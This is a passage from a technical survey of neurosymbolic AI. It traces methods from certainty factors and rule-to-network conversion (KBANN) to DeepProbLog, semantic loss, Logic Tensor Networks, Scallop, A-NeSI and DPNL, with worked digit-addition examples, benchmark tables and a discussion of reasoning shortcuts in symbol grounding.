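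*An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013), a study from 1988, followed this up with a formal test of simple Bayes, the Dempster–Shafer method and a close relative of certainty factors, all using the same probabilities from the same expert. On 24 usable cases, simple Bayes and the relative of certainty factors each gave the best available diagnosis 17 times, and the Dempster–Shafer method gave it 12 times. Simple Bayes beat the relative of certainty factors only in the expert's ratings of how well each method's full list of probabilities matched his own beliefs, and that difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07).

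Heckerman (2019), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, later summarized the experiment as showing that simple Bayes was more accurate than both alternatives. That claim is stronger than the 24 cases support for certainty factors, which picked the right disease about as often as simple Bayes. The cases do show that a poor formula can substantially reduce accuracy, as the Dempster–Shafer method did.

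Simple Bayes has its own independence assumption, so Pathfinder's developers had to merge features that obviously went together, such as the size and the distribution of dead tissue. Pathfinder III still used simple Bayes. For Pathfinder IV, Heckerman wanted a network that represented the dependencies directly, and developed new techniques because the existing ones could not handle a field this large. Shortliffe came to agree with this direction, and the two conclude in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that belief networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

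### Choosing among numerical routines

MYCIN always used the same formula. The 1985 workshop in Seattle concentrated on problems where choosing the right calculation is itself difficult.

One example was a system from Carnegie Mellon University for solving sets of nonlinear equations. Numerical routines usually solve these by improving a guess step by step, and a routine that works from one starting point may fail from another. For example, arctan *x* = 0 has the solution 0, but Newton's method, a fast standard routine, moves further from it at each step when started at 2, going to −3.5 and then to 14. A program that detects this can switch to a slower routine that repeatedly halves an interval containing the solution. The midpoint of the interval from −3 to 2 is −0.5, and from there Newton's method reaches 0.08 and then −0.0003.

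The Carnegie Mellon system managed several routines on this principle. Its expert system tracked how each routine affected progress toward a solution and decided which to run next. Kitzmiller and Kowalik write that the system could reportedly solve sets of equations that none of its routines could solve alone, but they give no figures. The coupling was shallow because the expert system needed to know only whether a routine was making progress.

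North American Rockwell was developing a deep system, the engagement analyst's apprentice, to help analysts build a simulation from existing modules and then evaluate the results. Whether two modules belong in the same simulation depends on what each does, so the program needed detailed knowledge of every module.

Other participants presented systems for interpreting weather radar, controlling boron in nuclear reactors and pricing insurance. A large share of the workshop's systems were shallow, and few deep systems anywhere were fully operational. Developers had built most of the working systems for one specific purpose each, because there was no general method or language for coupling.

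Deep systems were new and took longer to build, and many tasks did not need them, so their shortage does not show that shallow coupling worked better. Kitzmiller and Kowalik considered shallow coupling preferable when a numeric routine only cleans up a signal and the rules only interpret it.

### Turning rules into a network

In all these systems, people had to write the rules, and in MYCIN they also had to choose the numbers. Victor Yu, who developed MYCIN's meningitis rules, adjusted many certainty factors before he found a scale that worked with the combining formula and the 0.2 cutoff. In 1976 emails, a colleague wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule without making the system worse.

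Towell and Shavlik's KBANN translates a set of rules into a neural network, then learns the network's weights from examples. It makes each condition and each conclusion a unit, and connects each conclusion's unit to the units for the conditions it depends on.

The temperature alarm from earlier shows how a network can represent a rule. The first step is to split the alarm's rule into two simpler ones, one for "above 60 and rising" and one for "either that, or above 70". Each rule gets a unit, which adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold and converts the result *z* into a number between 0 and 1:

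output = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

Suppose every connection has a weight of 4. With a threshold of 6, a unit with two inputs acts as an "and", because one true input contributes only 4 and two contribute 8. With a threshold of 2, it acts as an "or", because one true input is enough. The network then gives these outputs:

| Temperature | "Above 60 and rising" | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 65 and rising | 0.88 | 0.82 |
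| 65 and falling | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 75 and falling | 0.12 | 0.92 |

If we treat anything above 0.5 as true, the network follows the original rule. But its outputs change smoothly with the weights and thresholds, so gradient descent can improve those values. If the training examples include alarms when the temperature is 65 and falling, training can lower the first threshold until the alarm no longer requires a rising temperature. KBANN used a modified form of backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the gradient in a network with several layers. It could also add or delete units.

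Towell and Shavlik compared KBANN with ordinary backpropagation and with symbolic learning programs such as Cobweb, EITHER and Labyrinth-K. According to McGarry and colleagues, KBANN did better than these programs and coped well with noisy data. It also recovered from mistakes in its initial rules, even with fewer training examples. McGarry and colleagues call the results "quite impressive" but give no error rates, so the size of the advantage is unclear from their account.

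Fu's KBCNN also converts rules into a network. It learned to recognize promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene, and training exposed gaps in the initial rules. Hruska and colleagues used certainty factors as a network's weights and trained them. They tested the method by deleting parts of a network that gave advice about wine, then retraining it to see whether it could recover the missing knowledge.

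These methods are clearly useful when experts know roughly correct rules and examples are scarce. They are less useful for extracting knowledge from a trained network. McGarry and colleagues warn that if a network has learned a complicated relationship, there may be no short set of rules that describes it.

### Why most hybrids stayed modular

McGarry and colleagues judged that modular hybrids still dominated in 1999 and that unified ones, in which a neural network does everything, had made little practical impact. They knew the field well but did not publish a count of systems or of how many were in use.

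They blame the limited impact of unified systems on their complexity, the difficulty of making them larger, and the limited kinds of knowledge they could represent. The systems in the survey provide some evidence for this. RUBICON could not accept continuous measurements, which most industrial work requires, and its developer had not yet implemented variables, which let one rule apply to many objects. SC-NET created new units as it learned, and it could need many of them even for exclusive or, a function of two inputs that is true when exactly one of them is true. These examples show real limitations, but they don't show that those limitations kept companies from using unified systems.

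McGarry and colleagues' explanation for the success of modular systems is closer to opinion. They call these systems powerful and relatively easy to implement. That is plausible, since a developer can join an existing network to an existing rule base without changing how either works, but they do not compare development times or costs. Their best evidence is that some modular systems did useful work. The program that diagnoses faulty bearings performed well on data from real machines and led to several large projects. SCREEN, which analyzed spoken language before purely learned recognizers took over that field, needed few training examples and compared well with a symbolic system and with other hybrids. MacIntyre helped develop the bearing program and Wermter helped develop SCREEN, so McGarry's coauthors had practical experience of modular systems but were not neutral judges of them.

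## How can a neural network be trained through logical rules?

KBANN could learn from examples because it had turned its rules into a network. A later family of hybrids keeps the rules in symbolic form and trains a network through them. The network passes its probability distribution to the symbolic part, which calculates the probability of the correct final answer. That probability depends smoothly on the network's outputs, so gradient descent can adjust the network to raise it.

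### A training step on the digit sum

In the earlier example, the network reads image A as a 1 (0.7) or a 7 (0.3), and image B as a 2 (0.8) or an 8 (0.2). The probability of the training label, 9, was:

P(9) = P(A is 7) × P(B is 2) + P(A is 1) × P(B is 8) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of 0.38, or about 0.97. It would be 0 if the network were certain of two digits that add up to 9.

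The next step is to find how P(9) changes with the reading of A. Its derivative with respect to the probability that A is 7 is 0.8, the probability that B is 2, because 7 + 2 = 9. Its derivative with respect to the probability that A is 1 is 0.2, the probability that B is 8. Moving 0.01 of probability from 1 to 7 therefore raises P(9) by 0.01 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.006. Gradient descent shifts the reading of A toward 7, even though nobody labeled that digit.

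For B, the derivatives are 0.3 for a 2 and 0.7 for an 8. The first step therefore moves B slightly the wrong way, toward 8, because the network still favors 1 for A. This corrects itself. Suppose that gradient descent changes the digit scores directly, with a step size of 1:

| Steps taken | P(A is 7) | P(B is 2) | P(sum is 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
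| 2 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

After two steps, 7 is the most likely reading of A, and from the third step on, B recovers. A real network changes its weights instead of the scores. All images share those weights, so every other training example also affects how the network reads A and B.

Some labels are much more informative than others. An untrained network gives each digit a probability of about 0.1. If the sum is 9, each possible digit for A pairs with exactly one digit for B, so all ten derivatives are equal and the gradient favors no digit. A sum of 0 fits only two zeros, and a sum of 18 only two nines, so those labels identify both digits. The network has to learn from sums like these before it can learn from a sum of 9. *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming* (Rader and Russo, 2025) describes the same difficulty on a larger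 scale, where hundreds of thousands of solutions fit a label and the gradient can become uninformative.

### Weighted model counting

Adding up the pairs that give 9 is a case of weighted model counting. In logic, a model of a formula is an assignment of true or false to its variables that makes the formula true. Each assignment has a weight, which is the product of the probabilities of its parts. The weighted model count of a formula φ is the total weight of its models:

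WMC(φ) = Σ<sub>*x* makes φ true</sub> Π<sub>*i*</sub> P(*x<sub>i</sub>*)

If the variables are independent, this is the probability that φ is true.

Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate it with their alarm program, which in full also lets an earthquake set off the alarm. A burglary has a probability of 0.1, an earthquake 0.2, and Mary hears the alarm with a probability of 0.5. Of the eight possible assignments, she calls in three:

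| Burglary | Earthquake | Mary hears | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 |

The probability that Mary calls is the total, 0.14.

Each extra variable doubles the number of assignments, so listing them soon becomes impossible. An arithmetic circuit can reach the same total by sharing parts of the calculation: 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.14. The circuit multiplies 0.2 by 0.9, the probability of no burglary, because adding 0.1 and 0.2 would count the case of a burglary and an earthquake twice. This splits "burglary or earthquake" into two cases that cannot both occur, either a burglary or an earthquake without a burglary.

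### DeepProbLog

DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, a programming language in which facts have probabilities. Its addition is the neural predicate, a statement whose probability comes from a neural network. For example, digit(X, Y) states that image X shows the digit Y, and the network supplies a probability for each of the ten values of Y. To find the probability of a given sum, the system goes through these steps:

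1. It finds the rules and facts that could affect the answer and fills in the particular images and digits. If the sum is 1, only the digits 0 and 1 remain.
2. It runs the network on each image to get the probabilities.
3. It rewrites the remaining rules as one logical formula.
4. It compiles the formula into a form whose alternatives exclude one another.
5. It replaces each "or" with addition and each "and" with multiplication, which gives an arithmetic circuit, and evaluates the circuit.

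The same circuit also produces the gradient. Every point in it holds a pair, a probability *a* and its list of derivatives ∇*a*, and two rules from calculus combine the pairs:

(*a*, ∇*a*) + (*b*, ∇*b*) = (*a* + *b*, ∇*a* + ∇*b*)

(*a*, ∇*a*) × (*b*, ∇*b*) = (*ab*, *b*∇*a* + *a*∇*b*)

In the alarm program, this gives 0.45 as the derivative with respect to an earthquake and 0.4 for a burglary. When the probabilities come from a network, the chain rule carries the derivatives on to each weight θ:

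dL/dθ = dL/dP × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (dP/d*p<sub>i</sub>*) × (d*p<sub>i</sub>*/dθ)

In the digit example, the first factor is −1/0.38. The circuit supplies the middle factor, which includes the 0.8 and the 0.2, and ordinary backpropagation supplies the last. The network needs no special design as long as its outputs form a probability distribution.

The circuit for a sum depends on the label, not on the images. Single-digit addition has 19 possible sums, so DeepProbLog can build one circuit for each and reuse them. In that task, building a circuit took about 0.01 seconds on average, and running the network and the circuit took 0.002 seconds.

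Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a network that sees both images and picks one of the 19 sums. These are the accuracies on new images:

| Training examples | DeepProbLog | Network alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| 3,000 | 92.2% | 78.3% |
| 300 | 67.2% | 23.6% |

DeepProbLog's advantage over the network alone is largest when examples are scarce, although its results varied widely between runs with 300 examples. When adding two-digit numbers, with 15,000 training examples, it reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for the network alone. A digit reader trained only on sums of single digits also got 93.4% of the sums of two-digit numbers right without further training, because only the rule had to change.

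DeepProbLog was given the rule for addition, while the other network had to learn the sum of each of the 100 pairs of digits. The comparison therefore measures how many training examples a correct rule saves. It does not show that DeepProbLog would do better where nobody knows the rule. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) also argue that large pretrained models can now often read the symbols without such training.

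Rules can also protect training against wrong labels. When Manhaeve and colleagues replaced 60% of the labels with random numbers, DeepProbLog still reached 92.9% accuracy, while the network alone fell to 52.7%. They then added a rule stating that some unknown fraction of labels is random. This fraction was a probability in the logic program, trained by the same gradients as the network. With 80% random labels, the rule raised DeepProbLog's accuracy from 46.4% to 73.2%, and the learned fraction was 0.803.

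In another test, the program was a sorting procedure with one piece missing, the decision whether to swap two neighboring numbers. A network learned to make that decision from examples of unsorted and sorted lists. After training on lists of up to six numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 without error. An earlier method, which made a whole programming language differentiable, also succeeded when it trained on lists of two or three numbers, but it sorted only 21% of the long lists correctly when it trained on lists of four.

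Because training rewards only the final answer, the network can learn to assign the wrong symbols to its inputs and still fit the labels. For example, when all three numbers in an addition are images, it can classify every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

### Semantic loss

DeepProbLog needs a rule that leads from the symbols to a labeled answer. Some knowledge is about the outputs alone, for instance that an image shows exactly one digit, or that the road segments a network selects must form a connected route. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turn such knowledge into an extra term in the loss. The semantic loss of a formula is, up to a constant factor, the negative logarithm of its weighted model count:

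semantic loss(φ) = −ln WMC(φ)

The developer multiplies the penalty for breaking a rule by a chosen weight and adds the result to the usual loss. The penalty needs no label, so it also works on unlabeled images.

For example, a network might output 0.7 and 0.3 for two digits when the formula is "exactly one of these two digits is correct." The calculation treats the outputs as separate yes-or-no variables, so the formula's value is 0.7 × (1 − 0.3) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.58, which gives a loss of 0.54. With outputs of 0.95 and 0.05, the loss is only 0.10. Training on this term therefore pushes the network to strongly favor one digit, but the network has to learn which one from the labeled images.

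Xu and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with labels for only 100 of the training images. Trained on those 100 alone, it classified 78.5% of new digits correctly. Using semantic loss on the unlabeled images raised this to 98.4%. When all the labels were available, semantic loss made almost no difference. A simpler penalty for uncertain outputs reached 96.3% with the same 100 labels, so most of the gain did not depend on logic. Semantic loss has a clearer advantage for rules about routes and rankings, where there is no straightforward way to apply the simpler penalty.

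Semantic loss couples the symbolic and numeric parts only during training, so the trained network can still break the rule. An output layer that rules out invalid answers prevents this.

Xu and colleagues also proved that semantic loss is the only function, up to a constant factor, that meets a set of requirements they considered reasonable. One requirement is that a stricter formula can never have a lower loss than a looser one, so two formulas with the same meaning always have the same loss, even when they are written differently. Methods that use degrees of truth often lack this property.

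### Logic Tensor Networks

Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced a different way to make logic differentiable in *Logic Tensor Networks* (2016). In their Real Logic, a statement has a degree of truth from 0 to 1. An object, such as an image or a loan application, becomes a list of numbers. A predicate, such as "is approved", becomes a neural network that takes the list and returns a degree of truth. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) trains this predicate to return values near 1 for approved applications and near 0 for rejected ones.

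Arithmetic operations replace the logical words. "Not *a*" becomes 1 − *a*, and "and" is often multiplication. "For all" and "there exists" become kinds of average with adjustable strictness. A stricter "for all" gives more weight to the cases that break the rule, and a stricter "there exists" comes closer to the maximum. Training adjusts the networks to make the whole set of formulas as true as possible. *NeuPSL* (2022) describes this as optimizing under logical constraints relaxed into a loss function.

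*Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), a fuller account of the method, applies it to digit addition. The formula states that there are two digits that add up to the label, that the first image shows one of them, and that the second shows the other. For two-digit numbers, *logLTN* (2023) gives the constraint as:

∃ *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub>, *d*<sub>3</sub>, *d*<sub>4</sub> with 10*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub> + 10*d*<sub>3</sub> + *d*<sub>4</sub> = *n* :

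digit(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>1</sub>) ∧ digit(*x*<sub>2</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub>) ∧ digit(*y*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>3</sub>) ∧ digit(*y*<sub>2</sub>, *d*<sub>4</sub>)

This formula looks much like DeepProbLog's rule but gives different numbers. In the earlier example, the value is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the pair 7 and 2, and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the pair 1 and 8. With the strictest "there exists", the formula is true to degree 0.24, the larger of the two values. DeepProbLog adds them to get a probability of 0.38.

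### One formula, two readings

De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, use a formula that shows how far the readings can diverge. It states that anyone who is happy has coffee or a publication:

happy → (coffee ∨ publication)

Suppose "happy" has the value 1, and "coffee" and "publication" each have the value 0.5. Since "happy" is certain, the formula has the same value as "coffee or publication".

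| Reading | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, if coffee and publication are independent | 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) | 0.75 |
| Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic, where "or" adds the values up to a limit of 1 | min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) | 1 |
| Fuzzy logic in which "or" takes the maximum | max(0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

Under the Łukasiewicz reading, the formula is already completely true, so the loss is 0 and training leaves both values unchanged. Under the probabilistic reading, there is a 25% chance that a happy person has neither, so gradient descent still raises both values.

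The fuzzy values are the highest and lowest probabilities possible without assuming independence. The probability would be 1 if everyone had exactly one of coffee and publications, and 0.5 if the two always came together. Degrees of truth also make sense for vague statements, since half a cup of coffee might count as coffee to degree 0.5. They fit handwritten digits less well, because an image that gets 0.7 for the digit 1 is either a 1 or it isn't, and the 0.7 expresses uncertainty about which.

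Fuzzy values can also depend on wording. "Coffee or coffee" means the same as "coffee", but if "coffee" has a value of 0.5, the Łukasiewicz rule gives "coffee or coffee" a value of 1. When Xu and colleagues tried to build a fuzzy version of their loss for comparison, the result depended heavily on how they wrote the constraint, so they had to pick particular encodings to test.

### Why exact counting becomes expensive

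The probabilistic reading is more faithful to classical logic, but it can require far more computation. Two N-digit numbers can be read in 10<sup>2N</sup> ways: 100 for single digits, 10,000 for two-digit numbers and 100 million for four-digit ones. Only some of these fit a given sum. *A-NeSI* (van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that 6 pairs of digits add up to 13 and 64 pairs of two-digit numbers add up to 135. With 15-digit numbers, around 10<sup>15</sup> pairs can have the same sum. The paper also reports that DeepProbLog's time per answer grew about a hundredfold with each added digit.

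Exact weighted model counting is #P-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. A SAT solver can stop after finding one solution, while a counter has to account for all of them. Compiling a circuit helps if many examples can share it, but van Krieken and colleagues note that compilation can itself take exponential time and memory.

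Addition can take far less computation than the figures above, because a program can work through it one column at a time. Someone adding on paper works from right to left and remembers only whether to carry a 1. A program can do the same with probabilities. In each column, it considers ten possible digits for the first number, ten for the second, and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 200 combinations. Two 15-digit numbers therefore require 3,000 combinations instead of 10<sup>30</sup> readings, and the result is still exact.

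General-purpose systems have trouble with long additions because they don't always find such a shortcut, and many other problems have none. Marra and colleagues similarly note that the efficiency of the newer remedies depends on how well they exploit a problem's structure. Digit addition is a convenient test of scaling, but failure on it does not prove that exact methods cannot solve a task.

Fuzzy logic can run into the same problem. Evaluating a fuzzy formula takes time proportional to its length, but van Krieken and colleagues observe that writing out every case often makes the formula exponentially long. In their tests, Logic Tensor Networks averaged 80.5% on single-digit sums and 77.5% on two-digit ones, with very large differences between runs, and timed out on four-digit numbers.

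### Keeping only the likeliest proofs

A program can save time by leaving out explanations that contribute little. *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) presents a language that does this. In it, a proof is a set of facts that is enough to establish the answer, such as "A is 7 and B is 2". As the program runs, it keeps at most *k* proofs for each conclusion, chosen by probability, then does weighted model counting on only those proofs.

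With *k* = 1, the digit example keeps only the proof with 7 and 2, and its estimate of P(9) is 0.24 instead of 0.38. The gradient raises the probabilities of "A is 7" and "B is 2" and gives no support to "B is 8", so training on this example is more direct than with the exact probability. But if the network had given "A is 7" a probability of only 0.1 and "A is 1" a probability of 0.9, the kept proof would have been 1 and 8, and training would have reinforced the wrong digits. Early in training, when all digits are about equally likely, the choice of proofs is close to arbitrary.

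Li and colleagues recommend *k* = 3 as a good balance. On sums of two single digits, Scallop with this setting took 72 seconds for one pass through the training data, and DeepProbLog took 21,430 seconds (almost six hours). On sums of four single digits, Scallop took 77 seconds, while DeepProbLog took 40 days for only 4,000 examples. Keeping ten proofs instead of three raised Scallop's time to 4,329 seconds.

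The six-hour figure should be read with caution. MNIST has enough training images for 30,000 pairs, so DeepProbLog spent at least 0.7 seconds on each. Manhaeve and colleagues reported about a hundredth of a second for the same task, most of it spent on circuits that they could reuse. Some of the gap probably comes from how each team ran the software. In *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026) still expect Scallop to be faster in principle, because it can limit the proofs it considers and use database techniques, whereas ProbLog searches exhaustively.

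Scallop can also replace proofs with faster calculations, including one that uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", as some fuzzy logics do. Keeping the top proofs gave the best accuracy on six of nine tasks. The faster calculations gave the best accuracy on the other three, so a more accurate probability does not always train a better network.

Li and colleagues also tested Scallop on a simplified Pac-Man maze, in which a network identifies what is in each cell of an image and Scallop rules search for a path that avoids enemies. After 50 practice games, the system reached the goal in 99.4% of tests. A network that learned everything from the images reached it in 84.9% after 50,000 games. As with addition, the hybrid started with rules that the image-only network had to learn, as they acknowledge.

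### Learning to approximate the count

A-NeSI replaces the count with a second neural network. This prediction network takes the probabilities for all the digits and estimates the probability of each possible sum. It trains on artificial examples, which are cheap to make:

1. The system invents a set of digit probabilities, such as 0.7 for a 1 and 0.3 for a 7.
2. It draws one definite digit for each position according to those probabilities.
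3. An ordinary adder computes the sum.
4. The prediction network learns to predict that sum from the invented probabilities.

No step requires listing all the readings. The digit reader then trains on real images and their sums, with gradients that pass through the prediction network instead of a circuit. The prediction network gives the sum one digit at a time, so it needs only 152 outputs for two 15-digit numbers, which have almost 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> possible sums.

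Van Krieken and colleagues tested it on numbers of different lengths. The last row shows how often a digit reader with about 99% accuracy on single digits would read every digit correctly.

| System | 1 digit | 2 digits | 4 digits | 15 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 97.2% | 95.2% | Out of time | Out of time |
| DeepStochLog | 97.9% | 96.4% | 92.7% | Did not run |
| A-NeSI | 97.7% | 96.0% | 92.6% | 75.9% |
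| 99% accurate digit reader | 98.0% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 74.0% |

DeepStochLog attaches the network's probabilities to the rules of a grammar, which avoids listing every possible situation. Its preparation step still grows exponentially and ran out of memory beyond four digits. A-NeSI's accuracy on sums of two 15-digit numbers looks low because each sum has 30 digits to read, and a reader that is 99% accurate on each digit would score about the same. Its digit reader learned as well from long sums as from short ones.

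A-NeSI produced these results by choosing the most likely digit for each image and passing the digits to an ordinary adder. It was trained through graded values, but at run time it was the simple pipeline, with loose coupling. When the prediction network predicted the sum directly, accuracy at 15 digits was 54.7%, so an approximation too inaccurate to use for answers can evidently still provide useful gradients for training.

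The prediction network has to be reasonably accurate, though. A-NeSI found the lowest-weight path across a map from the game *Warcraft* in 94.6% of cases on a 12 by 12 grid, but only 17.1% on a 30 by 30 grid. Van Krieken and colleagues suspect that the prediction network was too inaccurate on the larger grid. They expect the approach to have more trouble when the symbols depend strongly on one another or the rules have little structure. Performance also depends heavily on the invented examples. When the prediction network trained only on probabilities that the digit reader had produced, accuracy at 15 digits was close to zero.

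### Searching with guaranteed bounds

The method in *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) indicates how far its estimate is from the true probability, which Scallop and A-NeSI do not. It fixes the symbols one at a time and checks after each choice whether the outcome is already certain. Suppose that a pair of two-digit numbers must add up to 63. If the last digits are 8 and 2, the sum ends in 0, so the program can discard all 100 readings with those last digits at once.

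The search can stop at any point and still give a range that contains the exact probability. In the digit example, the program might first check the pair 1 and 2, which has a probability of 0.56 and does not add up to 9, so P(9) is at most 0.44. If it next checks 7 and 2, which has a probability of 0.24 and does add up to 9, P(9) is at least 0.24. The midpoint, 0.34, is therefore within 0.10 of the exact value, which is 0.38.

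Valentin and colleagues compared several methods with similar, short training:

| System | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 91.0% | Out of time | Out of time | Out of time |
| Scallop, top proofs | 82.6% | 75.2% | Out of time | Out of time |
| A-NeSI | 88.5% | 78.0% | 59.3% | 70.2% |
| DPNL, exact | 91.0% | 87.4% | 83.2% | Out of time |
| DPNL, stopped early | 91.2% | 86.4% | 82.7% | 72.3% |

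All methods trained for longer on eight-digit numbers, which is why A-NeSI did better there than on four digits. A-NeSI's 59.3% is far below the 92.6% that van Krieken and colleagues reported after much longer training. The table therefore gives stronger evidence that DPNL can learn with less training than that its final accuracy is higher. At eight digits, DPNL's results varied greatly between runs, while A-NeSI's were stable and its reasoning was more than 50 times as fast.

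The time limit has to be long enough to decide most examples. When the task was to recognize valid 4 by 4 Sudoku grids of handwritten digits, a limit of 0.06 seconds per example gave 53% accuracy, barely better than guessing. A limit of 0.08 seconds gave 88%, and longer limits added little. On 9 by 9 grids, which have 10<sup>81</sup> possible readings, exact search ran out of time. Stopping early still gave 75.7% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for A-NeSI, when both started from a network that could already read digits.

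A developer can also train the network without using the internal structure of the rules. REINFORCE, a much older method, samples symbols from the network's probabilities, runs the program on them, and makes the samples that led to the right answer more likely. Valentin and colleagues tried it on a task in which a network judges the edge, shape and texture of a leaf, and a decision tree names the species. Training with REINFORCE gave 79.6% accuracy, against 80.8% for exact DPNL, a difference well within the variation between runs. Random samples often give the right answer in this task because it has only 120 combinations of features, but they seldom would among 10<sup>30</sup> readings. Marra and colleagues describe newer sampling methods, such as IndeCateR, whose gradient estimates vary less than REINFORCE's.

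### Faster circuits

Other recent systems keep the calculation and run it on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of operations at once. Circuits are hard to run efficiently on GPUs because their parts connect irregularly. KLay (2025) rearranges a circuit into layers that a GPU can process in parallel. DeepLog (2025) runs a more general kind of circuit on GPUs that can handle both probabilistic and fuzzy logic. Dolphin (2025) runs the symbolic steps on the ordinary processor and only the probability and gradient calculations on the GPU. Lobster (2026) compiles whole logic programs to run on the GPU.

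*XLOG* (2026) keeps both the network and exact inference on the GPU, which avoids copying data back and forth. It is meant for large, repeated workloads, such as queries over millions of facts or long training runs that reuse one circuit. Digit addition is too small to benefit much, since copying takes only about 10% of a typical training step.

Faster hardware shortens each operation but does not reduce the number of operations an exact method needs. If the time grows a hundredfold with each added digit, as van Krieken and colleagues found for DeepProbLog, hardware a hundred times as fast can handle numbers only one digit longer in the same time.

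## Do networks trained through rules learn the right symbols?

Training on final answers can correct a wrong reading of the symbols only if that reading leads to a wrong answer somewhere in the training data, and often it doesn't. Suppose that two images each show a 0 or a 1, and the label says only whether the digits differ. A network that calls every 0 a 1 and every 1 a 0 satisfies every label:

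| True digits | Label | Network's reading | Answer from that reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Same | 1 and 1 | Same |
| 0 and 1 | Different | 1 and 0 | Different |
| 1 and 0 | Different | 0 and 1 | Different |
| 1 and 1 | Same | 0 and 0 | Same |

These are all the possible pairs, so no further example of this kind can reveal the swap. The swapped network and the correct one have the same loss, and gradient descent may find either.

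A reasoning shortcut is a wrong assignment of symbols to inputs that still gives the right answers in training. It is a failure of symbol grounding, which means connecting a symbol to the raw inputs it stands for.

### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a formal definition. Let *p*(*C* | *X*) be the probabilities that a network gives to the symbols *C* when it sees the input *X*, and let *p*\*(*G* | *X*) be the distribution of the true symbols *G*. The network has learned a reasoning shortcut if:

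- it makes the training labels as probable as any setting of its weights could;
- *p*(*C* | *X*) is not the same as *p*\*(*G* | *X*).

The first condition excludes ordinary mistakes, which better training or more examples could remove.

If the network always reads the same true symbols in the same way, its behavior amounts to a relabeling α, which turns the true symbols *g* into the symbols that the network reports. Let β be the rule that computes the answer. The number of relabelings that fit the training data is then:

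Σ<sub>α</sub> 1{β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data}

The expression in braces equals 1 if true and 0 if false. One passing relabeling is the correct reading, and the others are shortcuts.

In the example with two binary digits, the number of shortcuts depends on whether the network processes the two images together or separately. If it processes them together, it can label each of the two equal pairs either 00 or 11, and each of the two unequal pairs either 01 or 10. That makes 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 relabelings that fit, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the same network processes each image separately, it has only four options: keep the digits, swap them, label everything 0 or label everything 1. The last two would make all pairs equal, so the swap is the only shortcut.

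A label shared by *M* combinations of symbols multiplies the count by *M<sup>M</sup>*, provided the network can relabel whole combinations and the training data include them all. In digit addition, ten pairs of digits add up to 9, so that sum multiplies the count by 10<sup>10</sup>.

Ordinary digit addition has no shortcuts when the same network reads each digit separately. If both images show the digit *d*, the network reads both as some digit *c*. The label is 2*d*, so 2*c* = 2*d*, and *c* must equal *d*. This helps to explain why DeepProbLog could learn to read digits from their sums.

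The argument holds only if the training set includes examples in which a digit appears twice, or others that are equally informative. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, consider a training set with only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network can satisfy both by reading 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading. The network must read 5 correctly to satisfy 5 + 5 = 10, and the other sums then determine 4 and 3, and finally 2.

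Whether a network learns the right symbols depends on the rule as much as on the examples. If *A* and *B* are each 0 or 1 and the label is 2*A* + *B*, every combination has its own label, so no shortcut exists. If the label is "*A* or *B*", three of the four combinations share a label, so a network can confuse them and still predict the label correctly.

### When wrong symbols matter

Shortcuts are harmless if the rules and kinds of input stay the same and people need only the final answers. The swapped network is just as good as the correct one at telling whether two digits differ. A reasoning layer that guarantees compliance with its rules still does so under a shortcut, because it derives the answer from whatever symbols it receives.

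Problems start when someone reuses the symbols. If the swapped network has to add its digits, it gives 0 + 0 = 2 and 1 + 1 = 0. The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues has a more serious example, a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights makes the right decision every time. But if engineers put that network in an ambulance and added a rule allowing it to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on when there were people in the road.

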